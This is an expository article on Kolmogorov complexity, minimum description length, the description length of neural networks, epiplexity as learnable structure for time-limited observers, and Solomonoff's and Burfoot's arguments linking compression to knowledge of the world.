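By the Kraft inequality, the sum of 2^-length over all halting programs cannot exceed 1. Each program of at most m bits adds at least 2^-m to this sum, and longer programs add to it too, so fewer than 2^m halting programs are that short. Setting m = n − c shows that fewer than 1 in 2^c of all n-bit strings have a program at least c bits shorter than the string. This limit holds on every universal machine, including V.

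In the other direction, every string has a program that simply contains it and prints it. To mark its own end, the program also has to state the string's length. It can do so by writing the length in binary, preceded by an equal number of ones and a zero. For a string of 8 million bits, this adds 47 bits. In general,

K(x) ≤ n + 2 log2 n + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a quantity that stays below some fixed limit for all strings.

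A long string of fair coin flips therefore almost always has a complexity close to its own length. This lets us call an individual string random. A thousand heads in a row is as probable as any other sequence of a thousand tosses, but unlike nearly all the others, it has a very short program. The result also limits how far natural data can be compressed. The sensor noise in a photograph resembles coin flips, so even the shortest program for the photograph would have to encode most of that noise.

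### No program computes K

The phrase "the least number that nobody can describe in under twenty words" seems to describe that number in eleven words. A version of this paradox proves that no program can compute K(x) for every x.

Suppose such a program existed. A search program could go through all strings, shortest first, use it to compute the complexity of each, and print the first string whose complexity exceeds n. The counting bound guarantees that there is one. The search program consists of a fixed part, say 10,000 bits, and the number n. If n is one million, it takes 41 bits in self-delimiting form, so the whole program is 10,041 bits long. But by definition, no program of a million bits or less prints that string. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute K.

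Upper limits on K(x) are easier to find. We can start with a program that contains x and prints it, then run all possible programs in turns, giving each one more and more steps. As we go, we keep the shortest program found so far that outputs x and stops. Its length eventually reaches K(x), but we can't tell when. Grünwald and Vitányi quote Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover's summary: "You know, but you do not know you know". We can't tell because some shorter programs will still be running, and no general method can determine whether they will ever stop.

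*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem that Chaitin published in 1974. Any system of axioms has a limit L such that no proof in the system shows that a particular string has a complexity above L. To see why, consider a program that goes through all proofs in order until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above L, and then prints that string. The program needs to contain only the axioms and L. If L were larger than the length of this program, the string's complexity would be below L, and the proof would have shown something false.

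On typical machines L is often no more than a few thousand bits. A file of 8 million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of nearly 8 million bits, yet such a system cannot prove that it has more than a few thousand. The combined length of a compressed file and its decoder is an upper limit on K, but for nearly all large files a matching lower limit cannot be proved. So if a compressor stores a photograph in 5 million bits, nobody can prove that a program of 1 million bits would not have been enough.

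### A model, coded data and a decoder

Although the definition of K does not mention probability, every generative model that a computer can run provides an upper limit on it. Let P be a computable model, which means that some program calculates P(x) to any desired precision, and let K(P) be the length of the shortest such program. Then

K(x) ≤ −log2 P(x) + K(P) + O(1).

The proof constructs a program for x by joining a general-purpose arithmetic decoder, the shortest program for P, and the codeword that arithmetic coding assigns to x under P, in that order. Each part marks its own end, so the machine can detect where the next one starts. The decoder runs the program for P, uses the resulting probabilities to decode the codeword, and prints x.

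−log2 P(x) is the number of bits for the coded data, K(P) is the number of bits for the model, and O(1) covers the decoding program, which is the same for all data and models, and the two extra bits that arithmetic coding may add.

For a thousand tosses of a coin that lands heads 3/4 of the time, the coded data take about 811 bits, and describing the model takes little more than the numbers 3/4 and 1,000. But a neural network with a billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 billion bits, so for a single photograph of 20 million bits, a bound that includes all the weights is far larger than the raw file. If the same network codes a million photographs, the weights add only 16,000 bits per photograph.

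The inequality gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest program. Under a fair coin, a thousand heads in a row have an ideal codelength of 1,000 bits, but a much shorter program prints them. Such exceptions are rare if the data come from P. By the Kraft inequality, the probability of drawing an x whose shortest program is more than c bits below −log2 P(x) is less than 2^-c. So if a model matches the source, the shortest program for typical data is at most slightly shorter than the model's code.

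Averaging over the source gives a close link with entropy:

H(P) ≤ Σ P(x) K(x) ≤ H(P) + K(P) + O(1).

The lower limit is Shannon's bound, which applies because the shortest programs form a prefix code. The upper limit comes from averaging the previous inequality. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) derives the same relation, with a constant that depends on the distribution.

Grünwald and Vitányi discuss an apparent counterexample to the theorem. A source that always emits the same complicated string has zero entropy, but the average complexity of its output is large. The theorem still holds because a description of the source also determines the string, so K(P) is at least about as large as K(x).

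For n tosses of a coin with a simple bias, K(P) grows only like log2 n, so the extra code length per toss approaches zero, even though the shortest-program code was not designed for this coin. This single code is therefore almost optimal on long data from every computable source with a short description, but nobody can compute it.

### Random bits as programs

The universal machine can also run on random bits. Suppose that it receives fair coin flips as its program. The algorithmic probability m(x) is the chance that it outputs x and stops. A program of length L comes up with probability 2^-L, so

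m(x) = Σ 2^-length(p), summed over all programs p that output x.

*Algorithmic Statistics*, by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, credits Solomonoff with first proposing a probability of this kind, as the basis for a general method of prediction. If the Mandelbrot picture has a program of 3,000 bits, the machine draws it with a probability of at least 2^-3,000. For most random pixel arrays of the same size, the probability is close to 2^-384,000,000.

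This is the random-bits decoder in its most general form. An arithmetic decoder turns coin flips into samples from one model. The universal machine can run that decoder with any computable model, and the coin flips determine which. With a probability of 2^-(K(P) + c), where c is the length of the decoder, the flips happen to spell out the decoder followed by the shortest program for P. The next flips then serve as a random codeword, and the machine outputs x with probability P(x). Therefore

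m(x) ≥ 2^-(K(P) + c) × P(x).

In this sense m is a mixture of all computable generative models, with more weight on those that have short programs.

Unlike an arithmetic decoder, the generator runs forever on some sequences of coin flips. Chaitin studied the probability that it halts, known as Ω. Grünwald and Vitányi note that the first 10,000 bits of Ω would be enough to determine whether any program of up to 10,000 bits halts. That includes programs that search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. No algorithm can compute the bits of Ω in general.

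Leonid Levin's coding theorem connects the generator with the shortest program:

K(x) = −log2 m(x) + O(1).

One direction is immediate, because the shortest program for x alone contributes 2^-K(x) to m(x), so −log2 m(x) cannot exceed K(x). To prove the other direction, we run all programs in turns and keep a running total of the probability found so far for each string. Whenever the total for x rises above another power of two, 2^-k, we reserve a codeword of k + 1 bits for x. The codewords reserved for x use at most m(x) of the Kraft sum, so there is room for all of them. The shortest codeword for x has at most −log2 m(x) + 2 bits. Anyone with the codeword can repeat the procedure until it reserves that codeword and then read off x. This decoder is computable, so U can simulate it using a fixed number of extra bits.

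The theorem implies that a string with no short program cannot be likely just because a vast number of long programs produce it. If 2^100 programs of 1,100 bits each output x, then m(x) is at least 2^-1000, so x must also have a program of about 1,000 bits. As with the earlier results, this length holds only up to a constant.

### Two-part codes and minimum description length

A two-part code states a model and then states the data with the help of that model. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) traces the use of such codes as a method of statistics to a paper by Jorma Rissanen from 1978. In its original form, his minimum description length principle selects the hypothesis H that minimizes

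L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number of bits that describe the data D given H.

Grünwald illustrates the trade-off by fitting a curve to points on a graph. A straight line takes few bits to describe but leaves large errors to encode. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points leaves no errors, but its coefficients take many bits and it mostly reproduces noise. A fairly simple curve with small errors usually gives the shortest total. Hurwitz and colleagues point out that, because a codelength of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^-L, minimizing the total length also selects the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability, if each hypothesis H has a prior probability of 2^-L(H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe it.

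In a 1973 talk in Tallinn, Kolmogorov proposed using finite sets as models to separate structure from noise in individual strings. A string x is encoded in two parts. The first describes a set S that contains x, and the second gives the position of x in a list of the members of S. Consider a sequence of 1,000 tosses with 750 heads and no other regularity. If the encoder and decoder both know the number of tosses, some possible descriptions are as follows, leaving out constant terms.

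| Set that serves as the model | Bits for the model | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| all sequences of 1,000 tosses | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| sequences with exactly 750 heads | 10 | 807 | 817 |
| the same, with the first 100 bits of the position fixed | 110 | 707 | 817 |
| only this sequence | 817 | 0 | 817 |

The Kolmogorov structure function describes this trade-off. For each number of bits α, it gives the smallest value of log2 |S| among the sets S that contain x and have complexity at most α. In the example, it starts at 1,000 and drops to about 807 once α is large enough to specify the number of heads. After that, each extra bit in the model shortens the position by only one bit, so it moves noise from the position to the model.

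The last three descriptions in the table are equally short, so we cannot choose between them by total length alone. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) calls the set that contains only x "too specific", because it includes random peculiarities in the model. We therefore take the simplest model that achieves the shortest total, which here is the set of sequences with 750 heads.

That model is also a generator, because the decoder produces another sequence with 750 heads if random bits replace the position. Grünwald and Vitányi apply the idea to a picture of rain. A sender with little capacity can tell the receiver that the picture shows rain, and the receiver can place the drops at random.

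This way of separating structure from noise has a serious problem for real data. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, proves that the structure function is flat for every string that shares little information with the halting sequence, an uncomputable list of which programs stop. For such strings, a very short model already gives a total length close to K(x). Roughly, the model can be a catch-all set such as "every output of a program with at most k bits that finishes within T steps". Everything specific to the data, including its grammar or physics, is then encoded in the second part as if it were noise. Epstein concludes that two-part codes need a restricted class of models.

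Practical versions of minimum description length restrict the models, for example to polynomials or to sources with a short memory, which also makes the codelengths computable. The result then depends on the chosen class and on the code for L(H), and the choice of code is partly a matter of convention. Still, as Grünwald and Vitányi report, Barron and Cover proved that if the true source belongs to the class, the two-part method eventually finds it.

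### Whether a network's weights count

Whether to count the weights depends on what the receiver already has. If the receiver has the trained network, the length of the coded data alone is an upper bound on K(x | network). Otherwise, an upper bound on K(x) has to include the length of a description of the network. In the inequality, this term is K(P), the length of the shortest description of the model, which may be much shorter than the file of weights.

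Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, compared several ways of accounting for the bits needed to describe a model. In one test, the receiver has 60,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and needs their labels. Listing the labels with no model takes 199,000 bits. A network with 98.4% accuracy on new images has more than 8.6 million bits of weights at standard precision, and more than 400,000 even after special compression. A two-part code that sends this network's weights is therefore longer than the list of labels.

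A prequential code sends no weights. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained model. The sender encodes the first part of the data with it, and the receiver decodes that part. Both then train their copies on it in exactly the same way, use the improved model for the next part, and repeat the process. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) attributes this principle to work by Philip Dawid and Rissanen.

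The thousand coin tosses can also be encoded with a model that predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(t + 2) after t tosses with h heads. This probability starts at 1/2, moves to 2/3 after one head, and approaches 3/4. The sequence takes 816 bits, almost the same as the 817 of the two-part code, although the message does not include the bias. A code that used the final bias of 3/4 from the beginning, without having to transmit it, would take 811 bits. The adaptive model needs five more bits because its early predictions are worse than its later ones, and these extra bits take the place of the description of the bias in the two-part code. The five-bit difference is called the regret, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) analyses for neural networks.

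On the MNIST labels, Blier and Ollivier's prequential code took 4,100 bits, about 2% of the length of the plain list, and the network reached an accuracy of 99.5%. The receiver also gets the trained network by training on the decoded labels. So a network with millions of bits of weights can be part of a very short description.

However, the 4,100 bits don't include the training program or the design of the network, and Blier and Ollivier also selected the settings that gave the shortest code. The figure is therefore incomplete as an upper bound on the complexity of these labels given the images. The missing constant is probably larger than the figure itself, because 4,100 bits is only 512 bytes and almost any complete program for training a neural network is longer than that. The same program could be used for a dataset a million times larger, where its length would hardly matter.

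A prequential code describes the data and the network together. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) splits its expected length into the entropy of the data and the sum of the KL divergences between the source and the model at each stage of training. The entropy part keeps growing even when the network has nothing left to learn, so the total is a poor measure of the network's complexity. A common estimate of that complexity subtracts the codelength of the data under the final network from the total. But Finzi and colleagues explain that both lengths are only upper limits on the corresponding complexities, so their difference need not be an upper limit on the network's complexity.

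Requential coding describes a network without describing its original training data. A student network generates candidate training examples from random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. A teacher network, trained on real data, selects among them so that the chosen examples follow the teacher's distribution. The message contains only the index of each chosen candidate, and the length of each index is roughly the KL divergence between teacher and student. The receiver regenerates the chosen examples and trains an identical student on them.

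For networks with 100 million parameters, Qiu and colleagues calculated code lengths per token 10 to 100 times shorter than with prequential coding, and total lengths below 4 bits per parameter. Among networks with the same loss, those with more parameters had shorter codes, so the number of weights can be a misleading guide to K(P). These codes describe the student, which imitates the teacher imperfectly. Qiu and colleagues computed the lengths without producing the messages, because encoding time grows exponentially with the divergence.

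## Theory for observers with limited computing power

Kolmogorov complexity sets no limit on how long a program may run or how hard it may be to find. This matters for pseudorandom generators, which are fast programs whose output no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a one-gigabyte file, or 8 billion bits. The generator and seed together make a fast program of a few thousand bits that prints the file. But a neural network trained on many such files, each made from a new seed, would need about 8 billion bits to encode the next one.

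### Why fast models cannot compress pseudorandom files

Finzi and colleagues prove that no model that runs in polynomial time can save more than about two bits, on average, on the output of a good generator. As in the earlier proof about predictors, a better model would serve as a fast test for generated files. Any model can save t or more bits on at most one in 2^t of all strings of a given length, so a fast model can save that much on generated files only slightly more often than on coin flips. Adding up the probabilities for t = 1, 2, 3 and so on limits the average saving to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., or one bit, plus a term that is negligible for a good generator.

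The generator does not help such a model encode a file. Running it on random seeds produces samples with exactly the right probabilities, but encoding a given file requires that file's probability, and computing this requires determining whether any seed produces the file. The theorem applies only when the seed is unknown, because a model made for one particular file could contain its seed.

### Moving the work into the decoder

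If the encoder and decoder both have the generator, but the encoder receives only the finished file, then the file is incompressible only if both have to be fast.

| Encoder | Decoder | Bits sent | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| unlimited time | fast | 256 | the encoder tries all seeds, and the decoder runs the generator |
| fast | unlimited time | 276 | the encoder sends a fingerprint, and the decoder tries all seeds |
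| fast | fast | about 8 billion | neither can find the seed |

The fingerprint in the middle row uses random bits that the encoder and decoder share in advance. Each of the fingerprint's 276 bits records whether the number of ones in a random subset of the file's positions is odd. Two different files agree on one bit with probability 1/2, and on all 276 with probability 2^-276. The decoder generates the file for every seed and returns the first one with a matching fingerprint. There are 2^256 seeds, so the chance that a wrong file also matches is at most 2^-20, or about one in a million.

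The same idea works for any string if the decoder tries all short programs instead of all seeds. *Universal almost optimal compression and Slepian-Wolf coding in probabilistic polynomial time* (Bauwens and Zimand, 2019) proves that a single fast randomized compressor can compress every string to nearly the length of its shortest program, even when the two sides share no random bits. For a message of m bits, a string of n bits and an error probability of ε, the overhead is proportional to log m × log(n/ε). Sending the random subsets along with the fingerprint would take more space than the string itself, so the compressor uses a kind of hash function that needs few random bits but may leave several candidates. To tell them apart, it adds the string's remainder after division by a random prime. *Optimal probabilistic polynomial time compression and the Slepian-Wolf theorem* (Bauwens, 2018)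 simplified the proof of an earlier version of this result by Marius Zimand.

The compressor needs the target length as input, which no program can compute in general. The decoder's running time also has no computable bound. Suppose there were a computable function t(n) such that every very simple n-bit string had a program of at most n/10 bits that printed it within t(n) steps. We could then run all programs of that size for t(n) steps and pick the first n-bit string that none of them prints. We can describe this string in about log2 n bits, so it is very simple, but no program of at most n/10 bits prints it within t(n) steps, which is a contradiction.

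Bauwens and Zimand also show that the compressor need not depend on which decoder will read its output. For instance, if the receiver has an old version of a document, the sender can transmit just enough bits to specify the changes without seeing that version. The encoder only computes a fingerprint and contains no model of the data, so the decoder has to find all the regularities. A program can therefore produce a short message without having learned anything about its contents.

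### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

To describe what a trained model can achieve, Finzi and colleagues limit the time for the whole task. A program P qualifies as a model only if, within T steps, it can calculate the probability of any given item and also produce a sample. The time-bounded description length of a source X is the shortest average two-part code that uses such a model:

MDL_T(X) = min over P of { length(P) + average of log2(1/P(X)) }.

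The length of the best program is the epiplexity, S_T(X), which is meant to measure the structure that an observer with limited time can learn. The average codelength of the data under that program is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which is meant to measure what remains unpredictable to that observer. In applications, X is usually a whole dataset rather than a single image or sentence.

Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program gives every string the same probability. A source that emits either 010101... or 101010... is low in both. Pseudorandom files have nearly the same values as coin flips, although their ordinary entropy is only the length of the seed.

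Averaging over the source is an important part of the definition. A time limit on two-part codes for individual strings does not work, because one short program can then serve as the model for every string. This program runs any program it receives, stops it when the time is up, and leaves everything specific to the string in the second part. The catch-all sets of the previous section cause the same problem. Epiplexity avoids it by requiring a model that assigns probabilities to all items.

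More computing time never lengthens the total, but it may move bits from one part to the other in either direction. Little is proved about how large epiplexity can be. If one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, but the proof does not identify any such source, and logarithmic growth is slow. The claim that text or images have far more epiplexity than this rests on measurements.

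### Estimates from training runs

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search through neural networks. Training a network with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and coding a dataset takes another 2N per token. For each computing budget, they look for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total code.

The simpler estimate of epiplexity is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. If the loss starts at 6 bits per token, falls in a straight line to 2 over a million tokens and then stays there, the area is 2 million bits. The loss on random data never falls, and on very simple data it falls at once, so the area is small in both cases. This estimate is the subtraction of prequential codelengths described earlier, which need not give an upper limit on the network's complexity. The argument behind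 it also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proves a weaker guarantee for networks that predict labels from inputs. On average, the regret is at least as large as the information the labels provide about the trained weights.

The more rigorous estimate uses requential coding and adds up the KL divergences between teacher and student during training. It corresponds to an actual code for the student with a known decoding time. Qiu and colleagues show that, with high probability, the real message exceeds this sum only by a small coding overhead and a fluctuation that grows with the square root of the number of messages. The method takes 2 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. Estimates from loss curves are usually several times larger, but the two methods ranked the datasets in Finzi and colleagues'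 tests similarly. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), both methods take too much compute to serve as a training objective for each batch of data.

### Three apparent paradoxes

A deterministic computation cannot add information in the classical sense. The output f(x) has a complexity of at most K(x) + K(f) + O(1), and applying f to a random source cannot raise its entropy. Yet AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, started from rules that fit into a few hundred bytes and ended with tens of millions of network parameters. A pseudorandom generator does increase time-bounded entropy, but it adds only apparent randomness. To see whether computation can also add learnable structure, Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata. These are rows of cells with the value 0 or 1, in which each new value depends on the cell and its two neighbours. There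 are 256 possible rules, and the experiment compared three of them:

- Under rule 15, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value.
- Under rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if the cell and its right neighbour are both 0, and otherwise takes the opposite of the left neighbour's value.
- Under rule 54, a cell changes its value if at least one neighbour is 1.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were trained to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row. Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were then estimated for datasets of 100 million output cells. After 48 steps, rule 15 has only shifted the pattern by 48 places. The loss fell almost at once, and both measures were low. With rule 30 the loss did not improve, so time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero. With rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly,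 which gave high epiplexity and moderate time-bounded entropy. The starting row determines the output under all three rules, so the true conditional entropy is always zero, and the rules differ in these measures only for an observer who cannot carry out the 48 steps.

The order of the data also mattered for the source that output its seed last, although it should not matter to an observer with unlimited computing power. Similarly, if f is a one-to-one, one-way function from n-bit strings to n-bit strings, predicting x and then f(x) is easier than predicting f(x) and then x. As n grows, the gap in time-bounded entropy eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n.

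Finzi and colleagues tested the effect of data order using chess games from Lichess. One version of the data listed the moves and then the final board, and the other listed the board first. Working out the board from the moves is routine, but predicting the moves from the final board requires inferring what happened in between. They trained models of 1 to 160 million parameters on about 5 billion characters. The board-first order had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, except at small computing budgets, where the difference disappeared. They then trained a 10-million-parameter model of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. Both models solved difficult chess puzzles equally well, but the board-first model was clearly better at sorting positions into nine levels of advantage.

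So the data that took more bits to encode produced the more useful model, which suggests that lower loss doesn't always mean more knowledge. However, the examples in the sorting task also began with a board, so the board-first model may have benefited partly from a familiar format.

The third paradox is that a model can learn more from data with a simple source than the generating program contains, even though no model has a lower expected loss than the true source. In one experiment, a program drew a random table of transition probabilities for eight symbols and used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. The model received the sequence and the table, but with the entries for none, some or all of the symbols removed. The generating program only looks up probabilities. A good predictor has to look up the entries it has and estimate the others by counting which symbols followed which earlier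 in the sequence. The model's final loss matched the theoretical value for a model that does both. Epiplexity was higher with one to seven symbols missing than with none or all eight missing, the two cases in which one method is enough.

A harder version hid up to five starting cells of a rule 30 automaton that ran for four steps. With h cells hidden, the loss fell to the theoretical minimum of h bits, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h, as we would expect if the network learned to check all 2^h possibilities.

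With unlimited time, a short program could calculate the same probabilities by averaging over every possible value of the missing information. The extra structure is useful only because this takes too long. Finzi and colleagues suspect that there is no fixed limit on how far a model's epiplexity can exceed the length of the generating program, but they have not proved it. They argue that the effect extends beyond autoregressive models. For example, a variational autoencoder generates data from a latent variable (an unobserved quantity). It needs only its decoder to produce samples, but training it also requires an encoder that infers the latent variable from the data.

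### Text and images

Finzi and colleagues also used the teacher–student estimate to compare web text, chess games and small greyscale images, with 5 billion tokens of each (single characters or pixels) and a limit of 6 × 10^18 operations. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. The images contained the most total information but had the lowest epiplexity, and over 99% of their information was unpredictable detail such as exact pixel values. Even for text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information.

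For larger datasets they used scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many trained models. If the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens D falls as (D0/D)^β, the loss-curve estimate for a dataset of M tokens approaches

β/(1 − β) × D0^β × M^(1−β)

as the computing budget grows. With the published constants and a trillion tokens, this gives about 90 billion bits for text, or 3% of the total description. For images of 32 by 32 pixels it gives about 5 billion bits, or 0.15%. If a learned code first turns small patches of the image into single tokens, the figure rises to 14 billion. Part of the gap between text and images therefore depends on how the images are serialized. The comparison is also per token, and a token of text, often a whole word, is a very different unit from a pixel.

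These measurements are supposed to explain why training on text helps with tasks as distant as robot control, theorem proving and forecasting, while training on images or video rarely helps so broadly. A network that has to store more structure in its weights has more to reuse on other tasks. The ranking fits this explanation, but the comparison did not test how well the text and image models transferred to other tasks, and the two kinds of data differ in many ways besides epiplexity.

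Experiments that change the selection of text provide a more direct test. Finzi and colleagues examined earlier results for ADO, a method that favours parts of the training data on which the loss is falling quickly. With 1.3 billion parameters and 125 billion tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, ADO had higher estimated epiplexity than ordinary sampling and better results on other tasks. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) selected data directly for high epiplexity. Over ten language tasks, this method had an average accuracy of 39.5% with 124 million parameters, matching ADO, and 43.3% with 1.3 billion, beating ADO. The paper also found that training only on the largest part of the Pile worked better than the leading selection methods, which makes the Pile a poor dataset for testing them.

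### Dependence on the observer

Epiplexity can fall sharply when the observer gets more computing time. Finzi and colleagues showed this by training models to predict the result of 64 steps of rule 54. One kind of model predicted the final row directly, and another wrote out every fourth row first. With little computation, direct prediction gave the shorter total code, and its epiplexity rose as computation increased, probably because the networks learned more about moving patterns and their collisions. Above a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step model suddenly did better, and both the total code length and the epiplexity dropped. It had probably learned the rule, which takes very few bits to describe. The collisions are real regularities, but an observer with enough computing time to run the rule no longer needs to store them. In principle, simulating physics could lower the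 epiplexity of photographs in the same way, but it would take an impossible amount of computation.

Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of simulated market prices, which may have high epiplexity for someone who sees only the prices and almost none for someone who also has the simulator's code.

The practical estimates come from a limited search over settings for certain transformers and training methods, and they leave out the code for the network design and the training program. Another architecture might give a shorter description of images and change their estimated epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues expect large differences between datasets to remain despite such errors. The estimates also depend on dataset size. By the formula for text, ten times as many tokens have about five times the epiplexity.

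High epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure is useful for a given task. For example, the board-first chess model was no better at puzzles. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) tested the connection between epiplexity and usefulness with programs that generate synthetic training data. Networks trained first on a program's output and then on Wikipedia text tended to predict that text better if the program's data had higher epiplexity, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and perplexity. The final loss on the synthetic data, a measure of its randomness, was almost uncorrelated with perplexity (−0.08). But epiplexity was less reliable for choosing between similar programs. In two of three automated searches for better programs, an intermediate program had higher epiplexity than the final one, although the final program led to better predictions.

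## The argument from short descriptions to knowledge

High epiplexity means that a model has to store a lot of structure, but that structure might concern the camera or the file format more than the scene. Three arguments connect short descriptions with knowledge of the world. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 argument is about prediction by an ideal observer, Daniel Burfoot's is about choosing between scientific theories, and Ilya Sutskever's is about neural networks that learn from unlabelled data.

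### Solomonoff induction

For prediction, Solomonoff used M(x), a close relative of algorithmic probability. M(x) is the probability that the output of a universal machine fed coin flips begins with x. The machine writes its output from left to right and cannot erase it. After the data x, the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x).

This amounts to predicting with a weighted sum over programs. Every program that has reproduced the data so far, however long, adds a weight of 2^-length to the symbol it would print next. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses a row of zeros as an example. One program prints zeros forever, and a longer one prints ten zeros and then only ones. Both fit the data after ten zeros, but if the second is 20 bits longer, its weight is about a millionth of the first's.

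Now suppose that the data come from a source μ whose probabilities some program can calculate, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest such program. The main theorem, as *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents it, is

Σ_t E[ Σ_a (M(a | x_<t) − μ(a | x_<t))² ] < K(μ) ln 2 + O(1),

where x_<t stands for the symbols before position t and a runs over the possible next symbols. The left side adds up the expected squared errors of all predictions in an endless sequence, and the right side is a fixed number. The errors must therefore shrink towards zero. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* credits the first bound of this kind to Solomonoff himself, 14 years after his original proposal.

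*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* explains that the proof starts from the weight M gives to the true source, μ. Up to a constant factor, M(x) is at least 2^-K(μ) × μ(x). Taking logarithms shows that a code based on M is at most K(μ) + O(1) bits longer than one based on μ, however long the string. This also limits the total KL divergence between M and μ. The squared error of each prediction is at most ln 2 (about 0.69) times its KL divergence in bits, and adding up these errors gives the theorem.

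Ignoring the constant, M can encode the Mandelbrot picture in about 3,000 bits, the length of its program. Any bit to which M gives a probability below 1/2 takes more than one bit to encode, so M can make this kind of error at most about 3,000 times. The theorem does not determine when the errors occur. For example, a source that prints a billion 0s and then only 1s has a very short program, but M will give the first 1 a very low probability. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends the results from bits to any finite alphabet, so the symbols could also be pixel values or audio samples.

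As an argument about learning, this has two premises:

1. Some program can calculate the probabilities of the source behind the data.
2. M gives every such source a weight of at least 2^-K(μ), apart from a constant factor.

The conclusion is that M learns to predict the data almost as well as someone who knows the source, with a total extra prediction error that depends only on the source's complexity. The second premise is a theorem, but the first is an assumption about the world. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) cites a remark by the statistician Mark Schervish that nature may not be subject to statisticians' limits on computation.

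We can drop the assumption if we weaken the conclusion. Sterkenburg shows in a one-line proof that, on any sequence, a mixture needs at most log2(1/w) more bits than a predictor to which it gives weight w. M is therefore nearly as good as every computable predictor, even if none of them predicts well.

Either way, the conclusion is about prediction. If M predicts video of a road well, that's because some programs in the mixture do, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that those programs contain anything like a description of a car.

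### Burfoot's compression rate method

Explicit descriptions are what Burfoot (2010), in *Compression Rate Method for Empirical Science and Application to Computer Vision*, hopes to get from compression. He thought that computer vision lacked a decisive way to compare theories. Controlled experiments are of little use there, since two photographs of one scene under the same light come out nearly identical, and this teaches nobody how to find the outlines of objects. His alternative has four steps:

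1. Collect a very large database of measurements of some phenomenon.
2. Develop a theory of the phenomenon and build a compressor from it.
3. Add the length of the compressor to the length of the compressed database.
4. Prefer the theory with the lowest total.

Burfoot illustrates the third step with a fictional contest to compress 870 billion bits of data from a physics experiment. The score is the length of a two-part code, the compressor plus the compressed data, with a scientific theory as the model. One theory compresses the data to 3.3 billion bits with a compressor of negligible size. A rival compresses them to 2.1 billion bits, but it loses because its compressor contains tens of thousands of parameters fitted to the data and takes up 6.7 billion bits, for a total of 8.8 billion.

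Precise predictions save bits if they come true. In another of Burfoot's examples, a physicist predicts that a ball will land after 2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, and a self-declared shaman predicts only that it will take between 1 and 30 seconds. The ball lands after 2.134 seconds. Both were right in a sense, but if the shaman spreads his probability evenly over the interval, the physicist's code for this measurement is about 5.1 bits shorter. Burfoot regards this as a graded version of Karl Popper's rule that a scientific theory must rule something out. A theory compresses data only if it moves probability toward the outcomes that occur, and it makes the file longer if it moves probability toward the wrong ones.

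His case that compression leads to knowledge runs as follows:

1. No code shortens all files, so a compressor that shortens a large database must exploit regularities that the data really have.
2. The shortest codes use concepts that correspond to real things, such as objects and their velocities.
3. Researchers who keep shortening the total will therefore discover such concepts, and they can reuse them for other purposes.

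The first premise follows from a counting argument, as long as the total length includes the compressor. PNG, for example, saves 40 to 50% on photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The second premise is a conjecture, which Burfoot later named the Reusability Hypothesis. He supports it mainly with examples.

### The roadside camera

The most detailed example is video from a fixed camera beside a highway. The background hardly changes, so most of the variation comes from passing cars. A first compressor could isolate the moving pixels and shift them forward according to each car's velocity, which works because cars are rigid bodies that obey Newton's laws. A better one could detect wheels, each a dark ring around a pale disc, and draw them from a position and a size instead of storing their pixels. It could also use the fact that most cars are a single colour,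 though windscreens would need extra work because of their reflections.

An even better compressor would recognize the make and model. If there are 1,000 common models, naming one takes about 10 bits, and the car's dimensions then need no more. For an unusual car, such as one painted in several colours, the compressor can use the cruder method. According to Burfoot, the researchers would end up with a vision system good enough to help a robotic car.

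Burfoot concedes that the best codes might not use ideas like "car" and "velocity", in which case the results would be of doubtful value. Even footage of one road might also vary too much for any progress. The example makes it plausible that knowledge of cars saves bits, but it doesn't show that this knowledge is the most efficient way to save them. The hand-built compressor he imagined contains wheels and velocities because its designers put them there. A neural network trained on the same video might save as many bits using regularities that nobody has a name for.

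Burfoot proposes a simulation test to accompany the codelength test. Researchers feed random bits to the decoder and check whether a human judge can tell the output from real recordings. Unlike a codelength, which is a single number, a sample can reveal what the model has missed, for example by showing a tree that casts no shadow. Because the test relies on human perception, it works for speech or street scenes but not for phenomena that people never encounter.

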